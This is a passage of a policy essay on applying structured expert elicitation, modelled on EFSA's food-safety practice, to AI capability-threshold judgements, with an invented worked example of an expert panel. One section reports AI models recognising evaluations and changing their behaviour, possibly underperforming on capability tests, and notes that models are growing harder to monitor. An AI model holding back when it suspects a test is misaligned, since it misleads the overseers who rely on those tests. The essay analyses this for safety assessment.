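For Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic again relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model, without counting their opinions. By November, the dispute over Mythos 5.2 was about measures of acceleration.

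Anthropic therefore seems to have replaced the survey instead of repairing it. Moving to measurements and concrete failures was reasonable, since both are better evidence than survey opinions. But people still have to weigh that evidence, and only the survey showed readers how many respondents had reached each conclusion. An elicitation could have used the new evidence and still reported those numbers.

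### The judgement redone: the question and the panel

The February judgement could have gone as follows. All the experts, numbers and reasons in this example are invented.

Two employees and an outside elicitor write the question. They start from the threshold's phrase "fully automate the work" and replace it with something that a study could settle:

*Take all the week-long assignments that Anthropic gave its entry-level researchers last year. Suppose that Opus 4.6 attempts every one, with the best tools that a team of five engineers could build in three months, and with the same information and supervision as a new employee. A senior researcher who does not know who did the work reviews each result. What percentage would the reviewer accept?*

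Nobody will ever run the full study, but its result would settle the question. Every expert is also judging the same set of jobs. The company's records show that reviewers accept 80% of the work of real entry-level researchers, so it counts the threshold as crossed if reviewers in the full study would accept at least 80% of the model's work. The experts learn the 80% figure only after they have described their whole range, so it can't anchor their estimates.

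Splitting the work into assignments does not capture how a junior researcher notices problems that nobody assigned and learns the team's priorities over months. The organisers record this as a limitation. The company treats a result above 80% as a reason for safeguards, even though the model might still be a worse colleague than a junior researcher.

Before anyone answers, Anthropic's leaders decide how likely it must be that the model has crossed the threshold for them to add safeguards. They consider leaving out needed safeguards nine times as bad as adding unneeded ones. If p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, adding safeguards is better when 9p is greater than 1 − p, or p is above 10%. They write this down, along with the rule that every expert counts equally.

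The panel has eight members. Three are employees: a heavy user of the model, an infrastructure engineer and a research manager. The other five are two academic researchers, a specialist in testing models, a manager who supervises junior researchers at another company, and a critic who publicly disputed the last judgement. They sign confidentiality agreements and use the model for two weeks on work they know well.

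### Private answers, discussion and a second round

The elicitor trains the group, runs a practice question and goes through the evidence with them, including the test on which an experimental scaffold doubled the model's performance. Each expert then privately gives plausible limits, a median and quartiles for the percentage of work accepted, with reasons. The elicitor waits until then to ask for the chance that the percentage is 80% or more.

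| Expert | Lower quartile, median, upper quartile | Chance of 80% or more, first round | Chance of 80% or more, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (employee) | 25, 35, 45 | 1% | 5% |
| 2 (employee) | 30, 45, 60 | 5% | 6% |
| 3 (employee) | 20, 30, 45 | 2% | 4% |
| 4 (outsider) | 35, 50, 70 | 15% | 12% |
| 5 (outsider) | 40, 55, 70 | 12% | 12% |
| 6 (outsider) | 30, 50, 70 | 15% | 15% |
| 7 (outsider) | 25, 40, 60 | 8% | 8% |
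| 8 (outsider) | 50, 70, 85 | 35% | 25% |
| Average | | 12% | 11% |

All eight would have ticked "under 50%" on Anthropic's original form, and the company would have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. The same beliefs, recorded as probabilities, amount to about a one-in-nine chance that it did.

The elicitor shows everyone the first answers under neutral labels, and the group discusses why they differ. Everyone explains their reasoning, including those with reassuring answers. It emerges that Expert 1 judged the model with today's tools, although the question allows three more months of work on them. Expert 8 counted assignments in which a person had to put the model back on track halfway through, which is more supervision than a new employee gets. Anthropic found the same sort of misreading among its five, but here Expert 1's misreading made the model look too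 weak.

Expert 3 describes how often the model sticks to a plan after new information has made it pointless. Expert 4, who had given the model mostly tidy problems, lowers their estimate. Expert 6 keeps their estimate and writes: "It completed 11 of my 20 test assignments. With better tools I would expect 12 or 13, but my assignments were easier than average, and I can't tell by how much."

Everyone then answers again in private. The average barely moves, but the answers are closer together and two known mistakes are gone. The employees average 5% and the outsiders 14%. The organisers leave that gap in the result rather than press the group to close it.

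### Applying the rule

The average is 11%, above the leaders' line of 10%, so the company adds the safeguards. In February 2026 that would have meant publishing a report on the risk of sabotage, which Anthropic did anyway. Under this procedure, however, its stated reason would have been an 11% chance that the model was above the threshold, instead of a finding that 0 of 16 people thought so.

The record has to make clear that the result is close. Without Expert 8, the average would fall to 9%. If the employees and the outsiders counted equally as groups, it would be just under 10%. The weights could therefore decide the outcome, so the leaders fixed them first.

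A mistake also matters least when the result is close. Suppose needless safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit and missing ones a loss of 9. If the probability that safeguards are needed is 11%, the expected loss is 0.99 units without them and 0.89 with them, so the leaders would lose little by choosing wrongly. At 30%, the expected losses would be 2.7 and 0.7.

The published record would include the question and its earlier drafts, the panel's profiles, the number of people who declined to join, both rounds of answers with their reasons, the rule, and the date the leaders set it. Readers would see which answers came from employees but not which employee gave them. Anyone on the panel could add a dissent. For example, Expert 1 might write that the outsiders had not used the model long enough to see it fail at a real project, and Expert 8 might write that the assignments were too short to matter.

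The company could later check part of the answer by building the tools, having the model attempt 20 of the assignments drawn at random, and sending the results to reviewers. If the reviewers accepted seven, the best estimate would be 35%. A true figure of 80% would be practically impossible, because a model that good would almost never do so badly. The result would also show which experts had come closest, and the company could use it as a seed question for the next panel.

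### Twenty-eight days

The whole exercise would take four weeks, provided the company had recruited a standing panel and signed the agreements in advance:

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Organisers write the question, an outside reviewer checks it, and the leaders set the rule |
| 3–16 | Experts use the model and read the evidence |
| 17 | Two hours of training, then the private answers |
| 18 | Elicitor prepares the anonymous answers and reasons |
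| 19 | Three-hour discussion, then the second private answers |
| 20 | Elicitor calculates the average, and experts check their recorded answers |
| 21–23 | Elicitor writes the record, and experts approve it or dissent |
| 24 | Leaders apply the rule |
| 25–28 | Company removes dangerous or secret details and publishes the record with the system card |

Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Mythos Preview on February 24, and the card came out six weeks later, on April 7. The four-week procedure would have fitted into that time. Experts would use the model for two of the four weeks, which can overlap with the company's other tests. Apart from that, each expert would need about a day, including time to write reasons and check the record.

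If a model's schedule allows only one week of use, the company could shorten that step, record that it did so and ask the experts to account for it in their ranges. It should not shorten the first two days, because most of February's problems were in the questionnaire before any employee opened it.

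## Where the comparison with food and chemical safety fails

AI developers have less time than food agencies and know much less about the harm they want to prevent. They also assess their own products, which keep changing. Some of these differences matter less than they seem to, but a few would make even a well-run elicitation of little use.

### Ten-week questionnaires and seven-week gaps

EFSA allows five to ten weeks for each round of a Delphi study, and a study needs at least two rounds, so it takes at least ten weeks. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 51 days later. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5 and GPT-5.5 on April 23, with GPT-5.4 in between. If OpenAI had started a two-round Delphi study on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the study would have finished between April 16, a week before GPT-5.5 came out, and June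 25, two months after.

Much of the work in a Delphi round does not have to wait for the model, however. A company could keep a standing panel of trained experts and write most of its questions in advance:

| Step | EFSA's estimate for a first round | With a standing panel and prepared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Write the questions | 1–2 weeks | 1 day to update them |
| Try them out on a few people | 1 week | 1 day |
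| Train the experts | 1 day | Already done |
| Wait for the answers | 2–4 weeks | 1 week |
| Collect the answers | 1 day to 2 weeks | 1 day |
| Analyse them | 1 week | 1 day |

The last column is a rough guess and adds up to 11 days. It has some basis, because EFSA lets organisers replace the full trial with a quick check in later rounds if the questions have barely changed. Other methods take even less of the experts' time. A workshop for Cooke's method lasts half a day to three days once the seed questions are ready, and a panel short of time can use one of EFSA's less formal options.

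Companies can also make time when they want to. Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It will also wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*). For the automated R&D threshold, this 14-day pause is a better time for expert elicitation than the release date, because a model that can automate AI research becomes dangerous as soon as the company's own staff use it. An 11-day exercise would fit into the pause, but the four-week version would fit only if the experts could start using an early version of the model before training ended.

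Lack of time is therefore a weak reason to skip elicitation altogether, but it rules out some of the steps that accompany an elicitation at EFSA. No company will hold a public consultation on a draft judgement between two releases seven weeks apart, so outsiders will have to comment afterwards and hope to influence the next judgement.

A standing panel also has a weakness that a new one doesn't, because members who judge six or seven models a year will tend to start from their previous answer. If each model is slightly better than the last and the panel adds a percentage point each time, its estimate could fall far behind the models without anyone noticing a mistake. The company could replace some members every year and compare the new members' answers with those of the continuing members.

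### A moving target

Bisphenol A had the same effect on mice in 2023 as in 2015, but EFSA cut its limit for the chemical 20,000-fold because the evidence and the agency's interpretation of it had changed. An AI model's abilities can themselves change, even if the developer never updates it, because they depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Opus 4.6's jump with an experimental scaffold showed this. An expert's assessment could therefore be correct in February and wrong by May.

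Food agencies have a milder form of this problem, since the harm a bacterium does depends on how people store and cook their food. EFSA specifies these conditions in the question, and it repeats its pesticide assessments when diets and farmers' habits may have changed. An AI company can also specify the conditions, as the rewritten question about Opus 4.6 did by stating which tools the model had.

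It could also give each judgement an expiry date. Suppose a panel puts the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 5% with today's tools and at 15% with the tools it expects in three months, and the company's leaders have decided to act at 10%. If the probability rises steadily, it will reach 10% in about six weeks, so the judgement should expire then. The company then has to ask again or add the safeguards. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) similarly want developers to keep updating their risk estimates as test results and incidents come in.

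An expiry date is useful only if the company can still act when it arrives. A developer can restrict or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one after publishing the weights, the numbers that make the model work. Its experts would have to estimate what the model could do with the best tools anyone might ever build for it, and honest estimates would have very wide ranges.

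### Models that suspect a test

Bacteria grow the same way whether or not a scientist is watching, but AI models increasingly work out that they are being tested, and some change what they do. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports such a change in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, where readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports more broadly that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

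The audit measured Mythos 5.2's behaviour, not its capability, so the 43% does not show that its capability scores are wrong. But a model that holds back when a task looks like a test would score below its true capability, and underestimating capability is the dangerous error when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Toxicology experiments can also distort what they measure. The mice in the key BPA study probably took in extra BPA from their cages. Researchers can fix that by using different cages, but nobody yet knows how to build a test that a capable model will reliably mistake for real work.

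An elicitor could treat test awareness like any other source of uncertainty and ask the experts by what factor a score would change without it. However, the experts would have very little evidence to use. The main complaint in cheema's post is that Anthropic published almost nothing about how test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, including whether it makes the model look better or worse. The company could collect some evidence by comparing the model's results on the same kinds of task in tests and in real projects done by its staff.

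This difference between models and toxins largely remains, because the agencies have no method for dealing with it. It even weakens seed questions, since an expert could score well by predicting how a model behaves in tests, when the threshold concerns what it can do outside them. The difference matters much less when a test shows that a model has a capability, because a model that breaks into a well-protected computer during a test can do so whether or not it detected that it was being tested.

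### Harms that nobody has counted

Toxicologists usually know how a chemical's effect grows with the dose, at least in animals, and can compare it with decades of results on other chemicals. EFSA says a problem is suitable for expert judgement only if relevant experiments, observations or measurements exist somewhere. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes that people caused with the help of AI.

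The absence of catastrophes so far is weak evidence about the size of the risk. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1%, the chance of ten years without one would be 90%, and if it were 0.01%, the chance would be 99.9%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore hardly help anyone choose between these two estimates, even though they differ by a factor of 100.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, ask when to believe experts' estimates of major accidents. They think it plausible that experts' judgments deserve special weight, but only on causes that are local and well understood. Without similar past cases and quick feedback, experts are often no more accurate than anyone else, but they give narrower ranges.

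Rae and Alexander also describe safety standards for critical equipment that require failure rates too low to demonstrate. They argue that an expert who accepts such a rate is endorsing the design and the process behind it, even if the answer is given as a probability. If a panel put the yearly chance that a model causes a catastrophe at under 0.1%, readers should also understand that figure as an endorsement of the company's tests and safeguards.

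The agencies do have to judge rare events, and they usually break them into steps. When a country wants to export a risky kind of plant to the EU, EFSA's experts estimate how many plants in every 10,000 would arrive free of a given pest. They can draw on what they know about the nurseries, the pesticide treatments and the inspections, even if nobody has found the pest in that trade. But breaking up a problem does not always make the answer more accurate. Rae and Alexander call the evidence mixed, because the list of steps may be wrong and experts may misunderstand which step they are judging.

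For AI, this approach runs into a further difficulty. Suppose the yearly number of successful attacks is the number of people who try, times the chance that they get past the model's safeguards, times the chance that they then succeed. Testing might narrow each of the two chances until the high end of its 90% range is three times the low end. But estimates of how many people would try might easily span a factor of 1,000. If the three errors are unrelated and follow bell curves on a scale of ratios, the 90% range for the number of attacks spans a factor of

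e^√((ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 1,000)²) ≈ 1,200

Perfect knowledge of both chances would reduce this only to 1,000. Years of better testing would therefore hardly improve the estimate of harm.

This problem is less severe for judgements about whether a model has reached a threshold, because experts can judge what a model can do without knowing how many people would misuse it. Researchers can also check those judgements, as they did in the laboratory trial with 153 novices. But where to put the threshold depends on how much harm would follow, and there may never be evidence that could prove experts' estimates of that harm wrong.

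### The power to demand data

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide in the EU must first submit safety studies. If the assessors find a gap, they can ask for more data, and the product stays off the market in the meantime. An AI developer, by contrast, decides for itself how much safety evidence is enough to release a model.

The contrast is slightly weaker than this suggests, because pesticide companies commission and pay for most of the studies in their own files. The agencies do not need to run the experiments, because the law specifies which studies a company must supply and the authorities can refuse approval if they are missing or poor.

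An AI company can put outsiders on its panel, but they won't have an agency's powers, because the company can take back any power it gives them. If the panel asks for a laboratory trial and the company doesn't want to pay for it, the experts can only widen their ranges and record the refusal. That would embarrass a company that cares about its reputation, but a pesticide company that refused such a trial would be unable to sell its product.

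Some people in the industry want to close this gap by law. In the essay that announced the training delay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license. Ortutay reports that he also wants evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", and a block on training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimate, and regulators compare it with limits set in advance. This would be similar to how the EU handles pesticides. The audit laws passed so far require less than this.

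Until a law changes this, a developer could follow EFSA's manual in full and still be assessing its own work, with all the conflicts of interest that involves. Anthropic added to its conflicts when it listed its shares on November 19 and raised $81 billion, because it now also has public shareholders who would prefer a reassuring answer.

### When the safety evidence is the secret

Chemical companies also have secrets, and EU law lets them ask EFSA to keep parts of an application confidential, such as details of how a product is made. The company has to show that publication could do it significant harm, and EFSA decides whether to agree. Even then, EFSA must publish information that forms part of its conclusions and concerns foreseeable effects on health. Readers can therefore see the results of a pesticide's tests on rats while its manufacturing process stays confidential.

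This rule would suit an AI company's secrets about its research methods reasonably well. It fails for biological and chemical weapons because the safety evidence is itself dangerous. The best proof that a model can help someone make a weapon would be a transcript of it solving the hardest steps, and nobody should publish that. Cybersecurity is in between, because a company has to hide a newly discovered flaw at first but can publish the details once the software's owners have fixed it and users have installed the fix.

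For weapons, the best substitute for public checking is a small group of cleared reviewers who can read everything and state publicly whether the company's summary is fair. But few people have the knowledge to do this, many of them know one another, and readers would have to trust them. A judgement on biological weapons will therefore never be as open to checking as EFSA's work on pesticides. The agencies' practice does support letting someone other than the company decide what stays secret, a modest reform that would endanger nobody.

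### Numbers that look better than they are

More generally, a formal procedure can make a weak judgement look strong. The engineer Granger Morgan, who has questioned experts about climate change and energy for decades, warns in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) against treating elicitation as a cheap and easy alternative to research. He argues that it is neither cheap nor easy, that it should build on the best available research, and that decision-makers should use it only when they would otherwise know too little to decide in time.

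An AI company could easily misuse elicitation by substituting it for a laboratory trial with novices. A trial takes months and costs a lot of money, while eight experts can fill in a form in an afternoon. The experts' estimates might be inaccurate, as the forecasts of the trial with 153 novices were.

EFSA argues for numbers partly because words are vague, and Morgan agrees that they are. *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, by Morgan, describes an exercise in which senior members of the US EPA's Science Advisory Board put numbers on the terms proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" differed between members by a factor of about 10,000.

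But Morgan adds that expert elicitation requires people who can predict the quantity, and many experts know a subject thoroughly without being able to predict anything about it. Morgan increasingly doubts that such people exist as questions move from natural science towards the behaviour of individuals and societies. By this standard, experts may well be able to estimate how often a model will succeed at a laboratory task, but nobody has shown that they can estimate how many people would use it to start an epidemic.

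Experts can be overconfident even when they have good data. Morgan shows the values that physicists recommended for the speed of light from 1930 onwards. For more than two decades, their margins of error did not include the figure accepted today, even though the physicists were careful and were measuring a constant of nature.

Calculation can add more false precision. Suppose one expert expects 2 attackers to make 10 attempts each, and another expects 10 attackers to make 2 attempts each. Both expect 20 attempts. If an analyst first averages their answers to each question, the result is 6 attackers making 6 attempts each, or 36 attempts. If the analyst keeps the full spread of answers but combines the two questions separately, the total could range from 4 to 100. For reasons like this, Morgan advises against combining experts' distributions before putting them into a model that is not a simple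 sum, and usually prefers to show the range of opinions. Risk models of AI misuse multiply many such estimates, so analysts should run the model separately for each expert before combining the results.

Rae and Alexander ask whether formal methods raise people's confidence in an estimate more than they raise its quality. They conclude that good questions and several experts improve judgements, but find no evidence that complicated processing of the answers beats a simple average. A formal process can therefore make a weak judgement look more reliable than it is, especially when readers see a precise figure and a list of experts and don't check further.

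Going back to words would not solve this, because "well below the threshold" also sounds authoritative and later events can hardly prove it wrong. It would be better to let experts decline to answer. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, experts could mark their confidence as "very low" but complained that they could not answer "I don't know" or say that a question was outside their field. If five of eight experts refuse to put a probability on a catastrophe, a company should publish that important result alongside the other three answers.

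The elicitor can also test how well an expert can support an answer. Morgan usually brings a younger researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer seems to contradict a study. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the study, but more often the expert has a reason for distrusting it, which then goes into the record. An expert on an AI panel who can't name any test result that would change their answer is probably expressing general trust or distrust of the company, and the published result should make that clear.

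None of this means that companies should wait for certainty. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* calls formal elicitation one of the few ways to combine scientific knowledge when policymakers cannot wait for conclusive evidence. AI companies often cannot wait either, and their leaders will rely on someone's judgement whether or not anyone records it.

### Where AI developers have the advantage

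In other respects, AI is easier to judge than a chemical. A standard cancer study in rats takes two years, with about 50 males and 50 females at each dose. If a dose gave 1 rat in 100 a tumour that rats otherwise never get, there would be a 37% chance that none of the 100 rats at that dose developed it. An AI company can run a model on a short task 1,000 times in a day. If the model does something dangerous in 1 run in 100, the chance of never seeing it in those 1,000 runs is about 1 in 23,000.

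Repeating a test can uncover rare behaviour but doesn't fix a flawed test. Long tasks also cost more to run, and trials with people are still slow. Still, if an expert on an AI panel objects that the testers used a poor prompt, the company can often try a better one before the panel's next meeting, whereas a toxicologist who thinks a study used the wrong dose may have to wait years for another study.

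AI developers can also keep their old models. If a new tool appears in June, they can give it to the model they judged in February and find out how much they missed. They can also test identical copies of a model with and without a tool, whereas the rats in a toxicity test always differ slightly from one another.

The biggest advantage is that experts who forecast test results soon find out whether they were right. A panel that made ten such forecasts for each of seven models would have 70 results per expert after about a year. If an expert gave a surprise a 5% chance in each forecast, but surprises happened 10% of the time, the expert would typically have had seven by then, instead of three or four. That is far more than EFSA knew about the people who judged its pesticides, though it would not prove that the expert was miscalibrated.
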